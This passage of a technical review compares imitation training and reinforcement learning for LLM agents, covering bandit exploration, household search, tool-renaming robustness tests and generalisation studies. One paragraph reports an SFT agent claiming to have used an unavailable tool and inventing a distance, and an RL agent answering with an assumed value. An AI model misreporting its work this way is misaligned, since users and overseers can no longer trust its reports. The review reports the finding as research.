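where $Q(a)$ is the arm's average payout so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. Untried arms come first. Suppose that after 22 pulls arm A has an average of 0.6 from 20 pulls and arm B an average of 0.3 from two. With $C = 0.5$, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.92, so UCB tries B again. If B still averages 0.3 after eight pulls, its score falls to 0.65 by step 50 and UCB stays with A.

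In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such tasks without further training. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) then measured *action coverage*, the share of arms that an agent has tried at least once, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Their agents had 50 pulls, and the results are averages over 64 bandits.

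With ten arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models tried 65 percent of them, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 percent. With 20 arms, the largest models tried only 45 percent. An agent that pulled arms at random would have tried about 92 percent. Coverage levelled off after roughly ten pulls, and it still did not rise when Schmied and colleagues extended some of the ten-arm runs to 100 pulls. Qwen 2.5 models tried at most 35 percent of 20 arms, and Llama 3 models tried at most 65 percent. Their developers had instruction-trained all of these models, but nobody had fine-tuned them on bandit demonstrations.

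Unlike in the board games, written reasoning led the models to try more options here. Without it, the Gemma models tried only about a quarter of the ten arms. An agent that reasons can notice that it has untried options, but in a board position its reasoning may only add arguments for the move it already favours. Labelling the arms with numbers instead of colours also raised the 27-billion-parameter model's coverage of ten arms from 65 to almost 90 percent.

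The test design partly causes the low coverage. Schmied and colleagues evaluated the models at a temperature of zero, which removes random variation. They also acknowledge that 50 pulls are too few for 20 arms. UCB spends its first 20 pulls trying each arm once. Over this short run, the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB, even though they tried fewer arms.

Schmied and colleagues found that RL on Gemma 2 2B's own reasoning raised its coverage of ten arms by 12 percent. They also fine-tuned the model on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB, and the resulting agents had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the recordings included the calculations behind each choice. Imitating an expert that explores can therefore produce an agent that performs about as well as the expert, at least on bandits similar to those in the recordings.

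In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Retaining by Doing*, examined how such agents behave as well as how much they earn. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on bandits with five arms and 50 pulls. For SFT they used about 32,000 individual decisions by UCB, each with its arithmetic written out. For RL they tried three rewards: the payout itself, a less noisy score of the chosen arm's true quality, and a point for matching UCB's choice.

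They then ran each agent for 300 pulls in 64 bandits. A *suffix failure* at step 50, a measure they took from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, means that the agent never pulls the best arm again from that step to the end. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on bandits of the training type were:

| Agent | Pulls of the best arm, all 300 steps | Greedy pulls, first 50 steps | Suffix failures at step 50 |
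| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 63.1% | 48.7% | 0% |
| SFT on UCB | 81.3% | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| RL, payout | 79.8% | 78.3% | 1.6% |
| RL, quality of arm | 81.1% | 83.7% | 3.1% |
| RL, match with UCB | 85.7% | 85.4% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 83.3% | 3.1% |
| Always greedy | 71.7% | 90.0% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training made this model find the best arm more often and lowered its regret, and the improvement held in runs six times longer than the training runs. But each also introduced some runs in which the agent stopped pulling the best arm early on. After training, the agents tended to pull the best arm either almost always or almost never within a run, so the averages don't show these failures.

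However, these failures are rare. The 6.2 percent failure rate is four of 64 runs, compared with none for the original model and two for UCB. If SFT had no effect on such failures, a split as uneven as four to none would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that the trained agents turn to exploitation sooner is much stronger because it comes from thousands of pulls.

In the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, imitation instead corrected a narrow policy. The original model abandoned the best arm by step 50 in 12.5 percent of runs, and SFT reduced that to 6.2 percent. Its share of pulls on the best arm over all 300 steps rose from 32.7 percent before SFT to 80.8 percent after. Training also helped the 7-billion-parameter model when the number of arms rose from five to ten. The original model settled on a poor arm early, while the trained agents kept performing well.

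Chen and colleagues attribute the greediness to a training signal dominated by greedy choices. UCB explores mainly at the start. As its bonuses shrink, it nearly always picks the arm with the best average, and over 300 steps 95.4 percent of its choices are greedy. A learner can match most of these choices without learning when to explore, which is roughly what the agent that earned a point for each match did. In 98 percent of its written reasoning, it used an altered formula with $\log(N(a)+1)$ in place of $\log t$. Under the real rule, a neglected arm's bonus slowly grows. With $C = 0.5$, an arm with two pulls has a bonus of 0.70 at step 50 and 0.84 at step 300. Under the altered rule, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the arm is pulled again, so the agent may never return to it.

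The SFT agent followed UCB more closely but depended more on the conditions of its training. When Chen and colleagues trained it on bandits that pay only 0 or 1 and tested it on bandits with negative payouts, it made mistakes in simple sums and often ignored its own results. In one such test, 78 percent of the time it chose an arm other than the one it had scored highest. This agent failed through bad arithmetic, which is a different problem from using too few actions. Greediness also made agents trained under milder noise perform poorly on bandits where noisier payouts made the best arm harder to identify.

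### Old search orders in rearranged houses

In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search simulated households for an object, a setting with more possible actions than bandits or board games. They tested a fine-tuned agent in houses with layouts similar to those in training but with objects in different places. In 84.5 percent of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order that appeared in its training data.

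That percentage is the sum of 52.7 and 31.8, which appear to be the figures for failed and successful searches respectively. Bae and colleagues conclude that the agent replays its training and does not adapt to what it observes. The failures are consistent with this, but the count alone does not establish it. If kitchens usually contain mugs, a sensible agent would start with the kitchen in every house, and its order would match the recordings even if this mug had moved. A stronger test would compare searches where the agent sees a clue to the new location with searches where it sees none. It would also measure how often a model without fine-tuning happens to follow the same orders.

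The agent's probabilities did change in response to evidence. In a separate analysis of successful searches, Bae and colleagues calculated how a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model spread its probability over possible locations. The entropy of this distribution was lower at the end than at the start in 59 percent of searches, with an average drop of 0.39, so the agent did not begin every search certain of where to look. Their own method, which keeps an explicit estimate of where the object might be and checks the place likely to reveal the most, reduced entropy in 84 percent of searches, with an average drop of 0.87.

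A model without fine-tuning also repeated itself. Bae and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in houses with varying layouts and pooled its actions over all runs. Its action entropy was 1.94, and only 21 percent of its action sequences were distinct. With their method, the figures were 3.11 and 50 percent. The agents they fine-tuned elsewhere in the paper are Llama models, so these figures do not compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

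In ALFWorld, with high-level plans from another system, Llama 3.1 8B completed 46.2 percent of tasks without fine-tuning and 81.3 percent with it. Adding the better of two versions of the paper's search method raised these rates to 67.9 and 91.7 percent, gains of about 22 and 10 percentage points. The original model had more failures to correct, so its larger gain does not prove that it searched more rigidly. Still, poor search was a substantial problem before imitation training, and fine-tuning improved overall success even if it made the agent's routes more uniform.

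### How much was narrow already?

Changing the prompt can make a model much narrower without any change to its weights. In the board-game study, an automatic method was used to improve the original Qwen3-8B model's prompt. The number of distinct games the model produced in 200 against a simple rule-based opponent fell from 96 with the first prompt to six with the improved one. The model played somewhat better with the improved prompt, but still worse than a program that only looks for immediate wins and blocks. Researchers who compare an agent that has a carefully tuned prompt with a fine-tuned agent that has a plain one could therefore attribute the effect of a prompt to imitation.

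Some repetition comes from the history in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models records of earlier arm pulls and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model then chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even though another arm had given higher rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time, but it usually chose greedily, picking the arm with the best rewards so far. Small models trained by behaviour cloning also tend to copy their previous actions. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the preference for frequent actions may come from pretraining, which is itself a form of imitation, or from limited ability.

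Greater ability did not remove the narrowness. When asked to apply UCB, the 27-billion-parameter model identified the right arm in its calculations 87 percent of the time. Even then, it chose the best arm it had already tried far more often than the arm its calculations favoured. In one example, the model gave the untried buttons infinite scores and wrote that they had high priority, but then pressed the green button again.

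The effect of SFT depends on where the model starts and how varied the demonstrations are. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT raised the greedy share of the larger model's first 50 pulls from 48.7 to 83.5 percent and lowered the smaller model's from 85.9 to 83.5 percent. Both ended almost exactly at the 83.3 percent of UCB, their teacher. In the board games, models trained on the single-move expert, whose play had no variety, varied their own moves very little.

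On this evidence, SFT causes most of the narrowing when a fairly varied model copies an expert whose actions vary little, as in the board games without reasoning. It adds little narrowing when the model was already narrow, and it can broaden the search of a model that explores less than its teacher. The household study doesn't clearly fit any of these cases, because Bae and colleagues do not report how varied the demonstrated room orders were.

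## Do agents learn what tools do, or only what they were called?

An agent trained on ALFWorld recordings writes "take" to pick up a knife. It may have learned what that action does, or only that the word "take" usually comes next in that situation. Ordinary test scores cannot show which, because the agent writes the same command either way. Researchers therefore rename the action, for example to "grab", while keeping its effect and description the same. They have tried this on household chores, online shopping, a navigation task and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. An agent that uses the description should score about as well as before, while one that depends on the old word will keep writing a command that no longer works.

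New names can make a task harder even for an untrained model, as probably happened in TextCraft, so the test needs an untrained model as a control. The control also shows how much of the gain from training survives the renaming. Suppose an untrained model completes 40 percent of tasks with either set of names, while a trained agent completes 80 percent with the old names and 60 percent with the new ones. With the new names, the agent keeps half of its 40-point gain from training.

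### Small changes to household commands

An early case comes from Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on three different datasets and then reworded ALFWorld's commands in four ways, adjusting the simulator to match. Two of the datasets, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, contain runs in ALFWorld. The third, their own AgentRefine data, does not. The table gives the percentage of 134 tasks completed:

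| Wording of the commands | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN data | AgentGym data | AgentRefine data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 22.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "clean … using" for "clean … with", and likewise for heat and cool | 23.1 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "move to" for "go to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "from … take" for "take … from" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item and its number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |

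Changing "with" to "using" in three commands cut the Agent-FLAN agent's success by two thirds. The same change made almost no difference to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. But the two agents trained on ALFWorld runs still did better than the Instruct model in seven of the eight comparisons with new wording. The Instruct model is an imperfect control because the fine-tuned agents started from the base model.

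Fu and colleagues also count a fifth "perturbation" that changes no wording. They removed the ALFWorld runs from the training data and retrained the models, and success fell to 1.5 percent for Agent-FLAN and 5.9 percent for AgentGym. The paper's averages include these figures, although they measure the effect of missing training data, not sensitivity to names. Over the four rewordings alone, Agent-FLAN averaged 38.2 percent and AgentGym 37.5 percent.

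The agent trained on AgentRefine data did slightly better with the new wording than with the old. Fu and colleagues made this dataset by having GPT-4o invent environments and tasks, then play both the game master and the player. The player makes mistakes and corrects them. Fu and colleagues left the mistaken steps out of the training loss so that the model learns only the corrections. They attribute the agent's robustness to this practice in self-correction.

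Their own control experiment points to another cause. With 8,000 training examples, average success over the original and the four reworded versions was 48.5 percent with the corrections and 48.8 percent without them. Halving the data had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 31.0 percent. The corrections did help on unfamiliar tasks. For instance, success on a set of planning puzzles was 21.7 percent with them and 11.7 percent without. This agent had never seen a recorded ALFWorld run, so it had no old wording to reuse when the wording changed.

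### New names in sixteen environments

Gu and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), and in February 2026 reported results for 16 environments. Six come from AgentBench, the benchmark behind Zeng and colleagues' training data, and ten from AgentGym, which supplies environments as well as recordings. A program between the agent and the environment rewrites the action names the agent sees and translates its commands back, so the tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same. Any command with an old name returns an error. One version replaces the names with synonyms, which several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning, and the other replaces them with meaningless symbols such as "z1" and "z2".

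The largest falls were in WebShop, Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, where the agent has two actions, "search" and "click". Gu and colleagues tested the AgentLM models that Zeng and colleagues had trained. The 13-billion-parameter model, which they call AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the actions were renamed "query" and "select", and to 3.1 when they were renamed with symbols. The smaller and larger AgentLM models scored below 3 with either set of new names. GPT-3.5 rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with the synonyms and 50.5 with the symbols, so the new names did not make shopping harder for every model.

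A second group, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), found the same collapse in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. AgentLM-7B's score dropped from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed the two actions "find" and "press".

The results with symbols are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues did not train on any recordings, scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. A model can therefore fail with meaningless names for reasons other than training to imitate agent runs. In WebShop, synonyms are the cleaner test because the untrained models scored nearly as well or better with them than with the original names.

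For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues could compare the same model before and after training. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, in a single pass over the recordings. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B:

| Environment and model | Old names | Synonyms | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, before training | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld, after training | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
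| SciWorld, before training | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld, after training | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop, before training | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop, after training | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training added 5 points with the old names but left the model 10 to 15 points worse than its untrained version with new ones. In SciWorld, a text simulator of science experiments, training added 26 points with the old names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. In WebShop, about nine tenths of the improvement remained with the new names. All four trained models scored higher than their untrained versions in SciWorld and WebShop with both old and new names. These models evidently learned something about the tasks, though they also came to depend on particular words.

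Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when they have few actions to learn and many recordings to learn from. This fits the results for Qwen3-8B, since AgentGym has 3,930 WebShop recordings for two actions but only 2,120 SciWorld recordings for 26. It fits the AgentLM models less well. Their training data had 351 WebShop recordings for two actions and 324 recordings for seven actions in a knowledge-graph task. Yet when the actions were renamed, AgentLM-14B collapsed on WebShop and lost only 3 to 7 points on the knowledge-graph task. The number of recordings per action cannot explain that difference.

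### Old commands after an error message

Gu and colleagues examined failed runs. In one, an agent shopping for a men's dress shirt used "click" to select a filter. The environment returned an error that named "press" as the replacement, and the agent used "click" again. Another agent, in ALFWorld, wrote "go to desk 1", received an error that gave the new command, "navigate to", and then wrote "go to drawer 1".

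Counts of old commands show that these were not isolated cases. When synonyms replaced the original command names, the trained Gemma 3 4B issued an average of 5.5 old commands per ALFWorld task and 13.2 per SciWorld task, compared with 0.01 and 0.15 before training. Trained Qwen3-8B issued 3.7 per SciWorld task but only 0.8 per ALFWorld task, even though its ALFWorld score fell by 14.5 points. Its old commands on ALFWorld may have been concentrated in long loops in a few tasks, or some of the failures may have had another cause.

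Renaming commands to synonyms sometimes lowered scores more than renaming them to symbols. In WebShop, trained Gemma 3 4B scored 50.6 with synonyms and 75.0 with symbols, and it issued an average of 4.0 and 0.1 old commands per task, respectively. A synonym like "press" may make the model more likely to predict the old command "click", whereas "z2" has no such association. Testing with synonyms alone would therefore make this agent look more dependent on its old commands than testing with symbols alone.

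### Measuring reliance on the old names

Failing with new names is indirect evidence of a preference for old ones. Gu and colleagues' metric, Interface Reliance, measures the preference itself. They give the agent two working names for every action, the original and a synonym, and count how often it uses each. The formula is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right)$$

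where $K$ is the number of tasks, $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ are the numbers of calls with old and new names in task $k$, and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant, usually 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean a preference for the old names. Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with the old names listed first and once with the new ones first, so that the order does not tilt the result.

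Suppose an agent makes nine calls with old names and one with a new name in one task, and three of each in another. Adding one to each count to smooth the ratios gives 10/2, or 5, and 4/4, or 1. The reliance value is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{5 \times 1}$, or about 2.24, whereas an ordinary average would be 3. Gu and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because an agent tends to stick with whichever name it used first, so a single long task can produce a huge ratio and dominate an ordinary average.

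In SciWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's reliance from 0.53 to 2.65 and Gemma 3 4B's from 0.88 to 7.69. The highest value, 15.5, is for the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM model in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. There, the renaming changes only the markers "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that precede the agent's text, and commands such as "take" keep their names, so the 15.5 measures reliance on an output format. It also depends on the smoothing constant, falling to 8.3 when $\alpha$ is 2.

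The reliance metric has a larger problem on WebShop. The same AgentLM model has a reliance value of 1.00 there, and the 70-billion-parameter model has 0.93, yet both earn almost no points when the old names are removed. The metric is measured while both the old and new names work, whereas the renaming test leaves only the new one. An agent can therefore use both names when both are available and still fail when it has only the new one.

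Several kinds of behaviour could produce a value of 1. An agent that always copies the first name on the list would use old names in one run and new names in the other, and the two would cancel out. An agent that used only old names in half its tasks and only new names in the rest would also score 1. If an agent made no valid calls at all, the smoothed ratio would be 1/1. Because the metric pools all the actions, a strong preference for the old name of one action could be offset by a preference for the new name of another. A low value is weak evidence that an agent understands its tools, unless it also succeeds with the old names removed.

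An agent's reliance on the old tool names can rise and then fall as training continues. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over Zeng and colleagues' data and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the old names, lowered it with the new ones and increased the reliance value. With further training, the scores with new names recovered and reliance declined slightly. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B were trained on SciWorld, the gap between scores with old and new names persisted through all eight passes. A developer who tracks only the score with the old names could stop training when the agent depends on them most.

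### Imitation and reinforcement learning in one sandbox

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) defined OpenAgent, a set of changes that goes beyond renaming, and used it to test agents trained by SFT and by RL on the same tasks. They built a sandbox of 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, with random strings in place of the real names and phone numbers. To find the location of a phone number, for example, an agent first looks up the name for that number and then the coordinates for that name.

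Both agents began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on 6,050 tasks. The SFT agent trained for 800 steps to imitate successful runs. The RL agent trained for 280 steps with GRPO, with a reward of up to 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. Lv and colleagues aimed for comparable computing budgets and trained both agents until their scores on ordinary tasks levelled off. They then tested them on 880 tasks with data that neither had seen. Most changes affected one tool at a time, and the table shows accuracy in percent when that was the tool for adult ticket prices. The change in the last row affected a chain of tools.

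| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym as the tool's name | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Random label as the tool's name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Familiar name on a tool that now does something else | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Empty result, with another tool available | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
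| Reversed dependencies between tools | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Both trained agents beat the untrained model in every row. The models trained on AgentGym recordings had done so in SciWorld and WebShop, but not with every set of names in ALFWorld. Synonyms had little effect here. Random labels lowered the SFT agent's accuracy by about a fifth of its ordinary level and the RL agent's by about an eighth.

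Misleading names reduced accuracy much more. Lv and colleagues kept the familiar name of the ticket-price tool but changed its description so that it covered only service fees, and they added a correctly described price tool under a new name. The SFT agent kept half of its ordinary accuracy, while the RL agent and the untrained model each kept about 70 percent. Both kinds of training had made the agent much more accurate, but only SFT had made it proportionally more dependent on the name.

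In Lv and colleagues' results for this test, SFT seems to have created most of the agent's dependence on surface names very early, and later training partly reduced it. They conclude instead that the dependence worsens as training continues. At 200 steps, the earliest SFT checkpoint shown, the agent had lost 68 percent of its ordinary accuracy. The loss shrank to 54 percent at 400 steps, 51 percent at 600 and 50 percent at 800. The loss on the coordinate-search tool followed the same course, while the loss on the distance tool was largest at 400 steps. The RL agent's loss on the price tool, by contrast, grew from 18 percent at its first checkpoint to 30 percent at its last.

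The two agents differed most in their response to error messages. When a tool returned an error that named its replacement, the RL agent usually switched and kept 97 percent of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 59 percent for the SFT agent. Lv and colleagues also scored how readily each agent abandoned the failed tool, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.72, the SFT agent 0.19 and the RL agent 1.00. The untrained model already responded to such errors fairly well, so SFT must have weakened that ability.

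In one task, the distance tool returned an error stating that it now required "mode=3". The RL agent repeated the call with the new setting. The SFT agent made up a meaning for the third mode and went on to look up a phone number. Lv and colleagues found that SFT agents often read an error as a successful result and continued with their original plan. They suspect that this comes from training on recordings of successful runs, where the observation nearly always confirms the last action. An RL agent makes mistakes during training and loses reward if it ignores the resulting errors.

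This advantage nearly disappeared when the tool returned an empty result without an error message. Both agents then kept only about 55 percent of their usual accuracy, so the RL agent had learned to follow explicit instructions better than it had learned to notice that something was missing.

Both agents also lost slightly more than half of their ordinary accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the dependencies between tools, compared with a loss of 31 percent for the untrained model. In training, an agent could go from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number and from a phone number back to a name. For the test, Lv and colleagues reversed the direction of each tool and explained the change in its description. In many runs, the agents acted as if the old order still applied. The RL agent had memorised a sequence that always worked in training, even though it learned from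 a score.

Some tasks could not be solved because the request lacked necessary information or an essential tool was broken. Neither agent was good at refusing them. When the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT agent claimed to have used it and reported a distance of 10,343.2. In one run, the RL agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. In another, it correctly said that it could not calculate the distance. Lv and colleagues attribute the forced answers to the reward, which treats every task as solvable and gives no credit for declining.

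The experiment used a small sandbox and a single 7-billion-parameter model. To check whether the artificial tools had caused the results, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service and retrained both agents. The differences between SFT and RL followed the same pattern.

### Adding failures and new names to the recordings

If clean recordings cause these problems, altered recordings should reduce them. Lv and colleagues tested this with *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*, which keeps the usual SFT loss but replaces 30 percent of the data with altered runs. Some of these runs contain an unexpected error followed by a correction, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and the rest use reworded tool names and descriptions. They generated the alterations without reference to the specific changes in the tests.

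The first three columns below show the change from ordinary accuracy, so a value near zero is best, and the last shows the percentage of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused:

| Training | Misleading name | Replacement tool | Reversed dependencies | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| SFT, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3 |
| With altered runs, 200 steps | +28.6 | +26.5 | +22.7 | 99.3 |
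| SFT, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With altered runs, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Errors and corrections only, 800 steps | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors and refusals only, 800 steps | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Rewording only, 800 steps | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Each alteration mainly fixed the weakness it resembled. The agent learned to follow redirections from corrections and to refuse from examples of refusals. Rewording helped with misleading names and, less predictably, with reversed dependencies. An agent that has to read descriptions to identify its tools may also be more likely to notice changes in the tools' inputs and outputs.

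The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. For reversed dependencies at 800 steps, the table lists a loss of 28.0 for the SFT agent, but the accuracies in the paper's detailed results imply a loss of 43 percentage points, or 52 percent of ordinary accuracy. The figures for replacement tools do not match either. The positive values at 200 steps mean that the agent did better on the altered tests than on the ordinary one, probably because it had not finished learning the ordinary tasks. The refusal measure does not count refusals of solvable tasks, so a rate near 100 percent would be less impressive if the agent had begun to refuse those too.

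Tajdini and colleagues add a direct penalty for treating equivalent tools differently. They replace every tool name with a neutral label such as "function_01", show the model the same task under two sets of labels, and penalise the KL divergence between its tool choices. When the agent is in use, a small program applies the neutral labels and translates the agent's calls back to the original tool names.

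They first applied the method to RL. Ordinary RL had raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 63.7 to 73.3 percent. When the request contained typos or the tool list contained distractors or cheaper and faster equivalents, average accuracy rose from 33.9 to 40.6 percent, so the gap widened from 29.8 to 32.7 points. With neutral labels, the RL model averaged 49.5 percent under these changes. Training on varied tool lists raised this to 54.2 percent and the KL penalty raised it to 56.1, so most of the improvement came from the labels and the variety.

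The method also worked on the AgentLM-7B shopping agent. After training to match its own earlier behaviour under different labels, the agent scored 76.0 with "find" and "press", up from 5.5. But the original agent had already scored 75.7 with the neutral labels, while Gu and colleagues' symbols had reduced its score to 2.4. AgentLM-7B can apparently shop without its old action names in some set-ups but not others, and neither group's results explain the difference. The extra training did not help when Tajdini and colleagues gave each action a name that suggested the other one, and the agent scored zero both before and after it.

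## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

In Lv and colleagues' sandbox of map tools, the RL agent kept more of its accuracy than the SFT agent under most changes. The broader claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from an earlier study of a card game and a navigation task.

### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test with changed rules, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them.

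The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real routes in New York. The model receives directions such as "First, turn right to face north" and moves forward, turns or stops, one action at a time. During training it writes each turn as a compass direction, here "north". In the changed version it has to write "right" instead. The prompt always includes the current rule, and both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

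Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on expert answers, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL with the PPO algorithm. In the card game, the reward ranged from 5 for a correct equation to −3 for an illegal one. In the navigation task, a correct action earned 1 and a wrong one −1. After a wrong answer, a checking program returned an error message and the model could try again, for up to five rounds in the card game and two in navigation.

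The table shows results under the changed rules, as the percentage of hands solved in the card game and of correct steps in navigation:

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as a model's capacity "to generate near-exact copies of training examples", but they inferred it from the fall in scores rather than by counting such copies. The inference is plausible for navigation. The directions contain both "right" and "north", so the model only has to pick out the other word, and the shared checkpoint could already do that at four out of five steps.

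The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the example routes all begin with a turn, and a route ends after two failed tries at one step. A model that always answers with a compass direction could therefore score close to zero without reaching the steps where "forward" is right under both rules.

In the card game, the new values also make the arithmetic harder, because no card was worth more than 10 in training. RL's gain on the changed game was small and grew with the number of rounds of checking and retrying. With the same computing budget, the score rose by 0.48 points with one round, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

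These retries also made the test more like the RL runs than like the SFT data, which consisted of single correct answers. Chu and colleagues therefore tried SFT on card-game runs that included mistakes and error messages. The score on the changed game still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. Testing one alternative dataset is not enough to establish that, and later replications have varied the data in other ways.

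Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules. They trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, where success went from 23.6 percent to 41.2 with RL and to 13.7 with further SFT. They then tested navigation models trained in New York on 18 new routes in nine cities, where success went from 16.7 percent to 77.8 with RL and to 11.1 with SFT. Those percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes, so RL gained 11 routes while SFT lost only one.

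### From mathematics to other tasks

Training can also affect skills unrelated to the new task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Transfer from mathematics to tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, was negative for all nine SFT models in their table and positive for five of the six RL models.

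The starting models differed, though. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had conversational skills to lose. All six RL models began as base models, which had more room to improve.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, it copied worked solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, which they had filtered for correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

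| Tests | Before training | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports a score of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four underlying test scores average 51.0. The planning test is the closest of the four to an agent's work, and SFT did slightly better on it, raising the score from 10.7 to 68.6, while RL raised it to 65.4. But on programming problems, SFT lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9 and RL raised it to 40.6.

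Some of the losses in the last row probably come from the form of the answers. On a test of telling factual statements from invented ones, the SFT model scored 2.3 percent, far below what guessing between two options would give. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT model's response was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", from the reasoning style of its training data. Reusing a pattern where it does not fit is a form of memorisation, but it does not show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

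### Staying close to the starting model

The usual explanation is that RL adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, whereas SFT can pull it towards any output in the data. Consider again the agent that gives commands A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where only A and B succeed. If it samples many commands and keeps the successes, the new distribution is

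$$q(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,r(a)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,r(b)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that among all the distributions that always succeed, $q$ has the smallest divergence $D(q \,\|\, \pi_0)$ from the start. The policies in this table all succeed every time:

| Policy after training | A | B | Divergence from the start in bits |
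| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes reweighted | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SFT, half the labels A and half B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| SFT, every label A | 1 | 0 | 1.32 |
| SFT, every label B | 0 | 1 | 1.74 |

SFT on varied labels leaves the model almost as close to its starting policy as the reweighted policy is. SFT on a single label moves the model much further, especially if the expert prefers a command that the model initially gave a lower probability.

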